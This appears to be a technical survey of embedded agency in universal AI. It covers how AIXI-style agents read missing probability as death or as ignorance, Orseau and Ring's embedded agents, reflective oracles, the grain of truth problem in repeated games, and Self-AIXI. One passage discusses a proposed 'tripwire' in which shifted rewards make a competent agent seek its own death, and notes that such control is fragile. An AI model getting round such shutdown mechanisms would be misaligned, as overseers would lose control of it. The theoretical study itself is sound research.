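The echo result depends on programs that stop producing output. No algorithm can filter these programs out of the mixture in advance, so someone has to decide how to interpret the probability they leave unassigned.

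In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the amount by which the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than 1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. A dead agent receives no more percepts, so its policy has no new history to respond to and it takes no further actions. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with reward 0 forever, even though the agent's design does not specify that reward.

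Because death implicitly counts as a reward of 0, adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices, which it normally wouldn't. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will avoid certain death, since 0 is the worst it can get. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes 0 the best it can get, and if all the rewards are then negative, the agent will take any action that kills it at once. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, but they add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

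AIXI can also come to underestimate its risk of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of this risk goes to zero as it survives, whatever the true risk. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent compares this hypothesis with a safe one that is otherwise the same. The probability of surviving 20 steps is about 0.12 under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so surviving that long shifts the odds about eightfold towards the safe one. Only death could shift them back, and the agent can't learn from its own death. The result applies only to the actions AIXI takes, so an AIXI that has never jumped off a cliff can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

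If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, joint AIXI with the wrong action sequence keeps expecting to die in an echo environment where nothing can kill it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also by Wyeth and Hutter, says there is no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It offers another interpretation, in which a program that stops producing output has failed to predict what comes next, and the agent is ignorant about it. The agent then considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures, and values a policy by the lowest expected reward among them. This worst-case value is a Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability.

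If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst future is one with no further reward, and the two readings give the same value. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. The paper describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. If the ending is read as death, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so action 1 is better. Under the ignorance reading, the worst future after the percepts stop still gives a reward of 1 per step, because that is the lowest possible reward. Always choosing action 2 then has value 4/3, so action 2 is better.

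The ignorance reading also removes the switch to suicide, since adding a constant to every reward now changes every policy's value by the same amount. This makes the tripwire look fragile, because it depends on a convention about silent programs that a designer could reasonably have chosen differently. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have found the right convention. They say that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a well-motivated way of normalizing might be better than either reading.

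### An agent that its world computes

A more drastic approach removes the boundary between agent and environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this in two stages. The first stage stores the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have, which may be different. A machine outside the environment still runs the program. In the second stage the environment runs it instead, so the agent gets only as much computation as its world provides.

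What remains is a block of bits in a world, and a question about how best to set them. Write π₁ for the initial bits, at most l of them, and πₜ for what the world has turned them into by step t. The best initial program maximizes V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here ρ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. AIXI's formula has a max at every time step, but this one has a single max, over π₁, which the programmers carry out before the agent starts. Every later step has only sums, because the agent's world computes everything the agent does.

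Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid like the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern they call its heart, and it scores 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so a good initial square might have to notice them and move out of the way. The three failures don't arise here because the agent is made of the same cells as its world, a glider can change how it decides, and a slow calculation may finish after the glider has arrived.

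Universal guarantees disappear when the environment has access to the agent's code. For each agent, there is then an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

Soares objects that someone has to supply ρ in Orseau and Ring's framework, and that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the equation explains little about how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring also admit that they greatly lack insight into ρ.

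In the MIRI interview, Orseau replies that the aim was a framework closer to the real world, and that if this makes theorems hard to prove, the difficulty comes from the world itself. This is a fair defense of the equation as a statement of the problem, but it doesn't answer Soares's complaint about what the equation leaves out. AIXI's formula specifies how to weigh hypotheses and plan with them, while Orseau and Ring's ranks finished programs without indicating how the top-ranked program would respond to an approaching glider.

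## How do reflective oracles avoid the paradox of self-prediction?

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its world but lost most of AIXI's theory. Reflective oracles preserve that theory and change what programs can compute, so that a predictor is no more powerful than the worlds it considers.

### Why a stronger oracle does not help

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why giving every program in AIXI's hypothesis class access to a deterministic oracle, one that always gives the same answer to the same question, does not bring a second AIXI into the class. The best predictor for programs that use the oracle makes predictions that those programs can approximate in the limit but not compute. A stronger oracle makes these predictions computable but also enlarges the class, so the best predictor for the larger class is again outside it, as happens with halting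 oracles.

A weaker oracle fails too. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that returns a program's output if it has one, and either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever. A predictor could then handle programs that run forever without having to identify them. But a program could query this oracle about itself and print the opposite digit. That program always halts, so the oracle has to return its true output, which is impossible because the program prints the other digit.

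### What the oracle must get right

The way out that Fallenstein and colleagues found in *Reflective Oracles* is to let both the programs and the oracle use chance. A query names a program T, an input x and a threshold p between 0 and 1. It stands for the question "On input x, does T output 1 with probability greater than p?" If T always outputs 0 or 1 eventually, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
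- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

T may consult the same oracle, which is why the oracle is called reflective. Each call uses fresh randomness, so a program that repeats a borderline query can get different answers.

A reflective oracle is in effect an infinite table that lists, for each query, the probability of a yes. The table must be self-consistent, because its entries affect what the programs do, which in turn determines which entries the rules allow. If such a table exists, program P can learn its copy's odds without running the copy. The copy can do the same with P, so no chain of simulations begins.

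### A program that defies the oracle

Let D be a program that asks the oracle whether D itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3. D can ask this because a standard technique lets a program obtain its own source code. D then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no.

If D outputs 1 with probability q and the oracle answers yes with probability a, then q = 1 − a, because D outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no.

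If q is greater than 0.3, the oracle must always answer yes, so D always outputs 0 and q is 0, a contradiction. If q is less than 0.3, the oracle must always answer no, so D always outputs 1 and q is 1, also a contradiction. So q must be 0.3. The oracle may then answer at random, and since q = 1 − a, it must answer yes 70% of the time. D outputs 1 in the other 30% of cases, so the table is consistent.

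The oracle's probability of answering yes, a, depends on what the program does with the answers. Suppose another program makes the same kind of query about itself ten times and outputs 1 only if all ten answers are no. Its probability of outputting 1 must also be 0.3, so (1 − a)¹⁰ = 0.3 and the oracle answers yes only about 11% of the time.

D could discover its own odds by asking the oracle about other thresholds, since the answer is always yes at 0.29 and always no at 0.31. This would not help it defy the oracle, because it still could not predict the next random answer. Other programs can likewise learn that D outputs 1 with probability 0.3, but not what it will output on a given run.

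### Why a consistent table exists

D involves only one query, but a full table has to be consistent with every program at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other in long loops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such a table exists by treating it as a fixed point, a table that an update rule can leave unchanged.

Start with two lists of guesses. One gives the probability of a yes for every query, and the other gives the probability of outputting 1 for every program, counting a half-finished run as a program of its own. Now update both lists:

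- For a query about T with threshold p, compare the guess for T with p. The new entry is 1 if the guess is greater, 0 if it is smaller, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- For a program, look one step ahead. If the step is an ordinary calculation, copy the guess for the state it leads to. If the step is a coin flip or an oracle call, average the guesses for the two possible next states, using the coin's odds or the listed probability of a yes. If the program has halted, enter its output.

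If the update can return the two lists it was given, the first list is a reflective oracle. The proof that such lists exist uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires the set of permitted new values to be convex, meaning that any average of two permitted values is also permitted. It also requires the update rule to be closed, meaning that if a sequence of guesses converges and their updates converge, the limit of the updates is a permitted update of the limit of the guesses.

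Both conditions depend on the oracle being free to answer at random when the probability equals p. If it had to choose between 0 and 1 in that case, the set of permitted values would not be convex, because it would not include 0.5. If a tie always meant 0, the rule would not be closed, because any guess above p, however close, would update to 1, while a guess of exactly p would update to 0.

A graph of a against q shows the same thing for D. The rules require a to be 0 when q is below 0.3 and 1 when q is above 0.3, which makes a step. D's behavior is the line a = 1 − q, which passes through the gap in the step at a = 0.7. Allowing random answers when q is exactly 0.3 fills the gap with a vertical segment, and the line crosses the segment at that point.

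This proof does not show how to find the table. Fallenstein and colleagues give a more practical method for some finite sets of queries. The programs in these queries must consult the oracle at most B times each, and only about queries in the set. The method turns n such queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, so ten queries with at most three calls each need 70 players. Any Nash equilibrium of the game, a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone, contains a consistent set of answers.

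### Programs that never answer

The general definition also has to cover programs that may run forever without output, so it uses two conditions. The oracle must answer yes if a program T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.2 and no for thresholds above 0.5. The rules don't fix the answer for thresholds in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "step reflective oracle" for the stricter of two definitions in use. Under this definition, the answers switch from yes to no at a single value in this range. If they switch at 0.35, the oracle treats the program as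 one that outputs 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 with probability 0.65. These two probabilities are called the program's completion. A completion never gives either output a lower probability than the program itself does.

An early version of the theory instead had the oracle answer 0 for any program that could fail to halt. jessicata (2015) reports in *Forum Digest*, a summary of this work, that formalizing Solomonoff induction became significantly simpler once the oracle could treat such programs more or less arbitrarily.

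A program can find the switching value by binary search. It tries a threshold of 0.5, moves up to 0.75 after a yes or down to 0.25 after a no, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries locate the value to within about a thousandth. If a threshold equals the value, the answer may be random, but the search still converges on the value from above or below.

The same search turns a program that may run forever into one that halts with probability one. At each step, the new program flips a coin and queries the oracle. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and stops. On tails, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. If the switching value is 0.7, the first four answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which are the first binary digits of 0.7. The program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1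 with probability exactly 0.7. It uses two coin flips on average.

### Finding an oracle in the limit

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the original existence proof did not establish whether the completed probabilities fell at any level of the computability hierarchy. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

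The algorithm numbers all queries and builds the table in stages. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, with entries rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a partial table, the algorithm runs each program named in those queries for k steps, stopping any program that makes a query beyond the first k, and checks whether the outputs so far violate the rules. This test takes finite time. If the table passes, the algorithm extends it by one query and refines the earlier entries slightly. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

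The search can't run out of candidates, because rounding the entries of a reflective oracle gives a partial table that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the algorithm revises it only finitely often. The entries therefore converge to a reflective oracle.

Nobody can tell when an entry has settled. A table that has passed a million stages may still fail when a slow program halts, and the proof gives no bound on how long this can take. The guarantees for a predictor that uses the finished oracle do not extend to one that uses an unfinished table.

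The result also shows that access to a reflective oracle is not enough to solve the halting problem. Suppose it were enough, and take the limit-computable oracle. A program that can solve the halting problem can determine when a limit-computable number has settled closely enough, so it could calculate the oracle's odds for a query about itself. It could then deterministically output the opposite of the likelier answer. But the oracle must answer queries about a deterministic program correctly, so this is a contradiction. Completion hides the information needed to decide halting. For example, a switching value of 0.35 does not show whether the program outputs 1 with that probability or sometimes runs forever.

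### A predictor inside its own hypothesis class

Solomonoff's prior belongs to its own hypothesis class in a narrow sense, because it is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. But its predictions are only limit-computable, and a world that depends on them is in general outside the class. Reflective Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because its hypotheses are the completions of all programs that use a fixed reflective oracle, and a program with the same oracle can compute its predictions to any chosen precision.

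Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor build the predictor by rejection sampling. To predict the bit after a string x, the predictor draws a program at random according to the prior, computes the probability that this program would have produced x, and keeps the program with that probability. Otherwise, it draws again. It then outputs the chosen program's next bit. If two hypotheses start with equal weight and give x probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the predictor selects the first five times as often as the second, as Bayes' rule requires.

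This method needs prior weights that a program can compute, and Solomonoff's weights can only be approximated from below. Wyeth and colleagues overcome this with a program Q that refers to its own completion. Write Q*(x) for the probability that the completion gives to the string x. Given x, Q outputs the next bit b with probability

[w(1)μ₁(xb) + w(2)μ₂(xb) + …] / Q*(x)

where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the hypotheses and xb is x followed by b. Q obtains the denominator by binary search, querying the oracle about Q without ever running Q. The denominator also concerns only bits that have already arrived, so the definition isn't circular. Completion can only raise the probability of b. Multiplying by Q*(x) then shows that Q*(xb) is at least the weighted sum in the numerator. The completed predictor therefore dominates every hypothesis in the class and is itself one of them.

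Such a predictor can handle a world designed to defeat it. Suppose the world always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Any computable predictor would be wrong at every step. But here the world is a program that uses the oracle, so it is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor converges to the true probabilities. Whenever the predictor gives one bit a probability above one half, the world outputs the other bit, so the forecast is off by more than one half. Because the predictor converges, this can happen only finitely often. After that, the predictor gives each bit a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle's random answers determine what the world outputs.

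The predictor still loses one bit at every step, but its forecasts are now correct, and no hypothesis in the class can improve on its total loss by more than a fixed amount.

### Learning a rule for part of a sequence

A predictor that can use its own forecasts inside a hypothesis can also learn rules that cover only part of a sequence. One such rule appears in the sequences of Lattimore and colleagues, where each bit in an even position copies the arbitrary bit before it. The ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail to learn this rule. Its normalized version does learn it, but there is no known bound on how quickly.

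Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns such rules and bounds its errors. The proof constructs a rival hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and uses the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. This rival is in the hypothesis class because programs with the oracle can compute those forecasts. Dominance therefore limits how far the rival can beat the predictor. On odd bits the two always tie, so the whole difference comes from even bits, where the rival never loses anything. It follows that

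total loss on even bits ≤ K + C

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C were 20 bits, the predictor would give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times in an infinite sequence, however the odd bits arose.

The same argument fails for the ordinary prior because its forecasts are only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that copies them on odd bits may not be in its class. The ordinary prior also loses probability to programs that stop producing output, which completion prevents in the reflective predictor.

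Kusum's main theorem covers rules that give a range instead of a definite bit, such as "after a 1, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". The rule may depend on everything seen so far, as long as a program can compute its bounds. Let dₜ be the distance from the forecast at step t to the permitted range, with dₜ = 0 inside it. If the true process obeys the rule, then

2 × expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C) ln 2

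With K + C = 20 again, the forecast would fall outside the range by more than 0.1 on at most about 693 steps on average. Kusum extends the theorem to statements about the next m bits, with a bound that grows slightly faster than m.

One consequence is that the reflective predictor learns partial rules that involve chance, which is still an open problem for the normalized predictor.

### Calibration on every sequence

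A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A Bayesian predictor is normally guaranteed to be calibrated only with probability one under its own beliefs, so it may be miscalibrated if those beliefs are wrong. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor has a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, including those that no program can generate even with the oracle.

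The proof again uses a rival hypothesis. Suppose the predictor kept giving 1 a probability of 0.7, but 1 occurred only 60% of the time. A rival that changed those forecasts to 0.6 and copied the rest would gain about 0.033 bits per changed forecast. If dominance limits the rival's total advantage to 20 bits, the error can't persist, because the rival would exceed that limit after roughly 600 such forecasts.

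Kusum's result applies to averages in which a forecast's weight changes smoothly with its value. It would not hold if forecasts were sorted into sharp categories. For example, suppose the next bit of a sequence is 0 whenever the forecast for 1 is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Every forecast above one half is then followed by a 0 and every other forecast by a 1, so at least one category stays badly calibrated forever. With smooth weights, forecasts just above and just below one half count almost equally, and their errors can cancel. Logical inductors have a related calibration property.

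Calibration is a weak standard by itself. A forecaster that always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 is calibrated on the sequence 010101…, even though it misses an obvious pattern. The reflective predictor does better because it also dominates the hypothesis that the bits alternate.

Kusum also constructs a reflective predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to recover every hypothesis in the class. It stores each hypothesis's probabilities in its forecasts after strings made of some number of 1s followed by a 0. A probability of 0.6, for example, is stored as a forecast of 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.533. Any sequence begins with at most one of these strings, so the stored values change at most one forecast along it, and the predictor keeps its dominance up to a factor of 3. It is unknown whether every dominant predictor in the class contains this information.

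### Many oracles, and no rule for choosing

D has only one consistent probability, but other programs have several. Let E be a program that queries the oracle about whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then outputs 1 if the answer is yes. The oracle is consistent if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers by flipping a fair coin. If a program never outputs anything, the oracle can treat it as outputting 1 with any probability. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, in games, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

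Wyeth and colleagues prove that for every computable probability distribution, there is a program whose completion equals that distribution under any reflective oracle. The class therefore contains ordinary computable worlds whichever oracle one picks. Oracles can still disagree about silent programs and about programs that refer to themselves or to one another. The choice of oracle can therefore matter in worlds that contain other predictors, which are the reason for introducing reflective oracles.

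The search that Leike and colleagues describe could serve as a convention for choosing an oracle, since it always finds the same one if the list of queries and the order in which it tries candidates are fixed. But a different list may lead to a different oracle, much as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal computer.

The guarantees also require the predictor and its world to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another. Requiring a shared oracle therefore assumes much of the agreement one might have hoped to explain, because the definition includes no process by which separately built agents would arrive at the same oracle.

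Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. They expect real systems to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Without an oracle to query, P would have to estimate its copy's odds from an unfinished calculation.

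## Can agents with a reflective oracle learn to predict one another?

Agents in a game have to act as well as predict. Each player's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect that player to do. Economists had worked on this problem for two decades before reflective oracles were introduced.

### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict one another accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

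The condition is hard to meet because each player plays a best response to its own beliefs, and the other players' beliefs must allow for that response. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium works but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but the diagonal argument shows that nobody can learn to predict every strategy in it, as Nachbar points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996).

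One small class does work for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which repeats the game between program P and its copy. The "grim trigger" strategy gₜ cooperates until step t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t, plus a version that never defects first.

If a player is almost sure that its opponent will start defecting at step 10, its best response is g₉, which defects from step 9 and so earns 5 instead of 3 at that step. If the player thinks the opponent will probably never defect first, its best response is never to defect first either. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. The best response is therefore in the class whatever weights the player starts with. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

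Leike and colleagues note that if tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer contains a best response to every belief about which of its members the opponent is. Suppose a patient player thinks its opponent is probably about to defect for good but may be playing tit-for-tat. Its best response can be to defect first and then cooperate again, in case the opponent returns to cooperation. This strategy is outside the enlarged class, because no grim trigger cooperates again after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

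### Why richer classes seemed impossible

Nachbar showed that the problem is general. Suppose player 1 wins at matching pennies when the coins match. For any deterministic strategy s for player 1, player 2 can run s and play the opposite side every time. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) calls such a strategy the evil twin of s. If a class of strategies treats the players alike and allows changes as simple as swapping heads and tails, it will contain the evil twin if it contains s.

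If player 1 can learn to predict everything in the class, it can learn to predict the twin. It would then see that s loses every round and would stop following it. So s is not a best response to player 1's beliefs, and the same argument rules out every other deterministic strategy in the class.

Randomizing does not help if the class also satisfies a condition called purity. Purity means that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing one might make. If a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy of this kind, and the evil twin argument has already ruled those out.

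The problem arises even in very simple classes. Suppose each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. A player's estimate of that probability will almost never make heads and tails exactly equal in value, so the player chooses heads with certainty in some rounds and tails with certainty in others. Neither player then behaves as the other believes. Nachbar proved that the class of strategies that ordinary programs with coin flips can carry out has the same inconsistency, at least for very impatient players.

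Norman (2022) offers a partial solution in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. Convergence requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the class. They can do this in coordination games, among others, but not in a set of more adversarial games that includes matching pennies.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the players are Bayesian. They replaced the money in matching pennies with prizes such as an ice cream cone and a milkshake. Each player privately values its prizes, and each value could be any real number in some range. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. After a given history, its forecast of the opponent's move is a fixed number, say a 12.7% chance of heads,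 and the probability that randomly drawn prize values make its two options exactly equal under that forecast is zero.

So the players don't randomize. But if each chooses heads or tails with certainty, they can't both predict well, because the one about to lose would switch. Foster and Young proved that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, however patient the players are and whatever learning rule they use. An outside observer might still see heads and tails come up at the equilibrium frequencies.

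### Best responses inside the class

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all strategies that programs can carry out with one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best responses, and the proof of this starts from a single player's point of view.

For player 1, the game and the other players form one environment, and it does not matter how much each contributes to the next percept. If the game is computable and the other players use the oracle, a single program with the same oracle can calculate the probability of each percept to any precision.

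Player 1 then needs the best action. It discounts later rewards, so a program can look far enough ahead to estimate the value of each action as closely as it likes. Estimates alone can never establish an exact tie, which is part of what makes exact AIXI so hard to compute. The oracle gets around this. Let V(H) and V(T) be the values of heads and tails, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let C be a program that outputs 1 with probability

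1/2 + [V(H) − V(T)]/2

The player asks the oracle whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, C outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either move is a best response. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs. So the class contains a best response to every environment built from its own strategies and a computable game.

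The player also doesn't know the others' strategies, so it models each opponent with a mixture ζ that dominates every strategy in the class, meaning that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the strategy gives it. The self-referential construction that puts a reflective predictor inside its own hypothesis class also works for strategies, so ζ is in the class. Replacing each opponent with ζ gives an environment that a program with the oracle can compute, and the class contains a best response to it. If every player chooses its strategy this way, all their actual strategies are in the class and ζ dominates them. Each player's beliefs then contain a grain of truth, which is the condition Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs to show that the players learn to predict one another's play.

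The same tools produce equilibria without learning. A program can obtain its own code and the other players' code, so there are programs that each compute a best response to the others. Together they form a Nash equilibrium, and they would still play best responses after moves that none of them ever makes.

### How two players of matching pennies come to randomize

Suppose two such players have played matching pennies long enough that both now forecast well, and that they care almost entirely about the current round.

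If player 1 thought player 2 had a 51% chance of playing heads, heads would be worth 0.51 to it and tails 0.49. The oracle would have to answer yes, and player 1 would play heads for certain. If player 2 forecast well, it would expect heads and play tails for certain. But player 1's forecast of 51% for heads would then be badly wrong. A forecast of 49% leads to the same contradiction, and so does starting from player 2's forecast of player 1.

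The forecasts are consistent only if each player gives each of the other's moves a probability of exactly one half. Both moves are then worth the same to each player, so a query about which is better is borderline and the oracle answers it at random. The odds of each answer must be close to even, or the forecasts would be inaccurate. The mixed equilibrium comes from these random answers, since neither player's program has a step that randomizes its move.

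This also shows how the class avoids Nachbar's theorem. A deterministic best response exists in principle, for example "play heads whenever there is a tie", but a program with the oracle generally can't detect the ties, so the strategy is typically not in the class. The class also violates purity, because it contains a randomizing strategy with no deterministic counterpart in the class. Given a numbering of all the programs, this strategy queries the oracle about program number t at step t and plays the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program number k, so the randomizing strategy is certain to disagree with it at step k.

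Foster and Young's theorem fails to apply for a different reason. It allows exceptions with probability zero, and payoffs that a program can compute, such as 1.01, are among them. There are only countably many programs, so a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly one that none of them can compute. Wyeth and colleagues explain that exact ties still occur because ζ includes programs that may never answer. The oracle decides how to complete these programs' odds, which gives it enough influence over the forecasts to make the two moves exactly equal in value.

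This answers the mathematical objection, but it is hard to see what could serve as the oracle in a real system. An agent that only estimates the two values will usually find one slightly higher, so Foster and Young's argument applies to it again.

### When the players don't know the game

The theorem for Bayesian players assumes that each player knows its own payoff for every combination of moves and sees all the moves. Players do not need to know the others' payoffs, or that the others are Bayesian. For any ε, with probability one there is a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by being the only one to change strategy.

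If the players also have to learn the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that there is another player. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, and either player could win every round by changing its strategy. Neither does, because each has the kind of dogmatic prior that can trap AIXI by making any deviation look disastrous.

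Thompson sampling adds the missing exploration, because the agent plans for one environment drawn at random from its beliefs instead of for the whole mixture. It has to keep each draw long enough for a plan to produce its reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 22 steps cover about 90% of the total weight on future reward. The agent gradually raises this percentage, so it keeps later draws for longer.

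In the example of the button and the door, the Bayesian agent gave the door a 40% chance of being good and pressed the button forever. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs has a 40% chance on each draw of acting as if the door were good, so it has about a 0.6% chance of still pressing the button after ten draws. If the door is bad, the sampler walks into the trap.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can compute, the probability that any given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds for any computable game, including those without repeated rounds. This class of environments again has to contain the players, and it does if the prior weights sum to one and a program can compute them to any precision. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the strategies.

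This guarantee is weaker than the one for known games in that lapses may never stop, although their probability shrinks towards zero. Players also don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so they may respond badly if someone makes one.

Leike and colleagues had already published the result for unknown games in 2016, with the proofs in Leike's thesis. They also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem followed immediately for Bayesian players in a repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, say that this second claim had no proof and no explicit construction of the strategy class. They add that the 2016 paper was wrong to require every player to know that the others are Bayesian.

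### What the players must already share

Nachbar warned that players need a good deal of coordination before the game begins if they are to both optimize and predict. The reflective oracle provides that coordination. In matching pennies, player 2's forecast of player 1 is accurate because player 2 queries the same oracle that settles player 1's ties. If each player had its own oracle, the proof would not guarantee that the forecast matched the actual odds.

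Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. *Fixed points in mortal population games* calls the grain of truth requirement very strict and proposes infra-Bayesianism as an alternative. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses can describe only part of the world, much as Newton's laws predict how an object falls but not tomorrow's weather.

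The theorems also don't specify when the players will converge. Meulemans and colleagues say that predictions converge very fast under a similar condition, which is fair if speed is measured by total error. Suppose ζ gives an opponent's strategy a weight of 2^−500, roughly what a 500-bit program would get. Dominance then limits the player's total extra loss to 500 bits. In a game with two moves, the player's forecasts could still be off by more than 0.1 in as many as 17,000 rounds on average, and the bound doesn't restrict when those rounds occur. It also doesn't cover the time needed to approximate the oracle, which has no known limit.

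*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to language-model agents, which Kang takes to sample from their beliefs instead of strictly maximizing. Kang assumes a grain of truth instead of constructing one, and excludes games like rock-paper-scissors. Kang also simulated copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing each other in five repeated games. Consistent with the theory, forecasting only the opponent's next move was enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, but equilibria that depend on later rewards and punishments required planning further ahead. Copies of one model probably have similar beliefs, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that different developers have built separately.

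Even if the players converge fully, they may do badly. Permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and two grim-trigger players can learn to play it, earning 1 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not guarantee the better outcome. It also assumes that each player's beliefs about its opponents are independent of its own choices, so P would not treat its decision to cooperate as evidence about what its copy will do.

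## What changes when an agent also predicts its own actions?

AIXI predicts its percepts but plans its actions instead of predicting them. A self-predicting agent uses its past actions to predict what it will do next, just as it predicts what the world will do next. Three recent designs work this way. They differ mainly in whether what the agent learns about itself can also inform its predictions about the rest of the world.

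### A forecast in place of a plan

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced the earliest of these designs, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It uses a mixture over environments, which learns only from percepts, and a mixture over policies, which learns only from the agent's own actions. The policy mixture therefore serves as a self-model that predicts what the agent will do after any history.

For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would receive if it took that action and then behaved as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Its formula has a max only at the current step, whereas AIXI's also has one at every future step. The method is called one-step planning, although the estimates still include rewards far into the future.

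Some reinforcement learning programs already do part of this. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches several moves ahead, trains a network to predict the result of the search, and uses the network to guide the next search. Wyeth and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as the extreme case, in which the prediction replaces the search entirely. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

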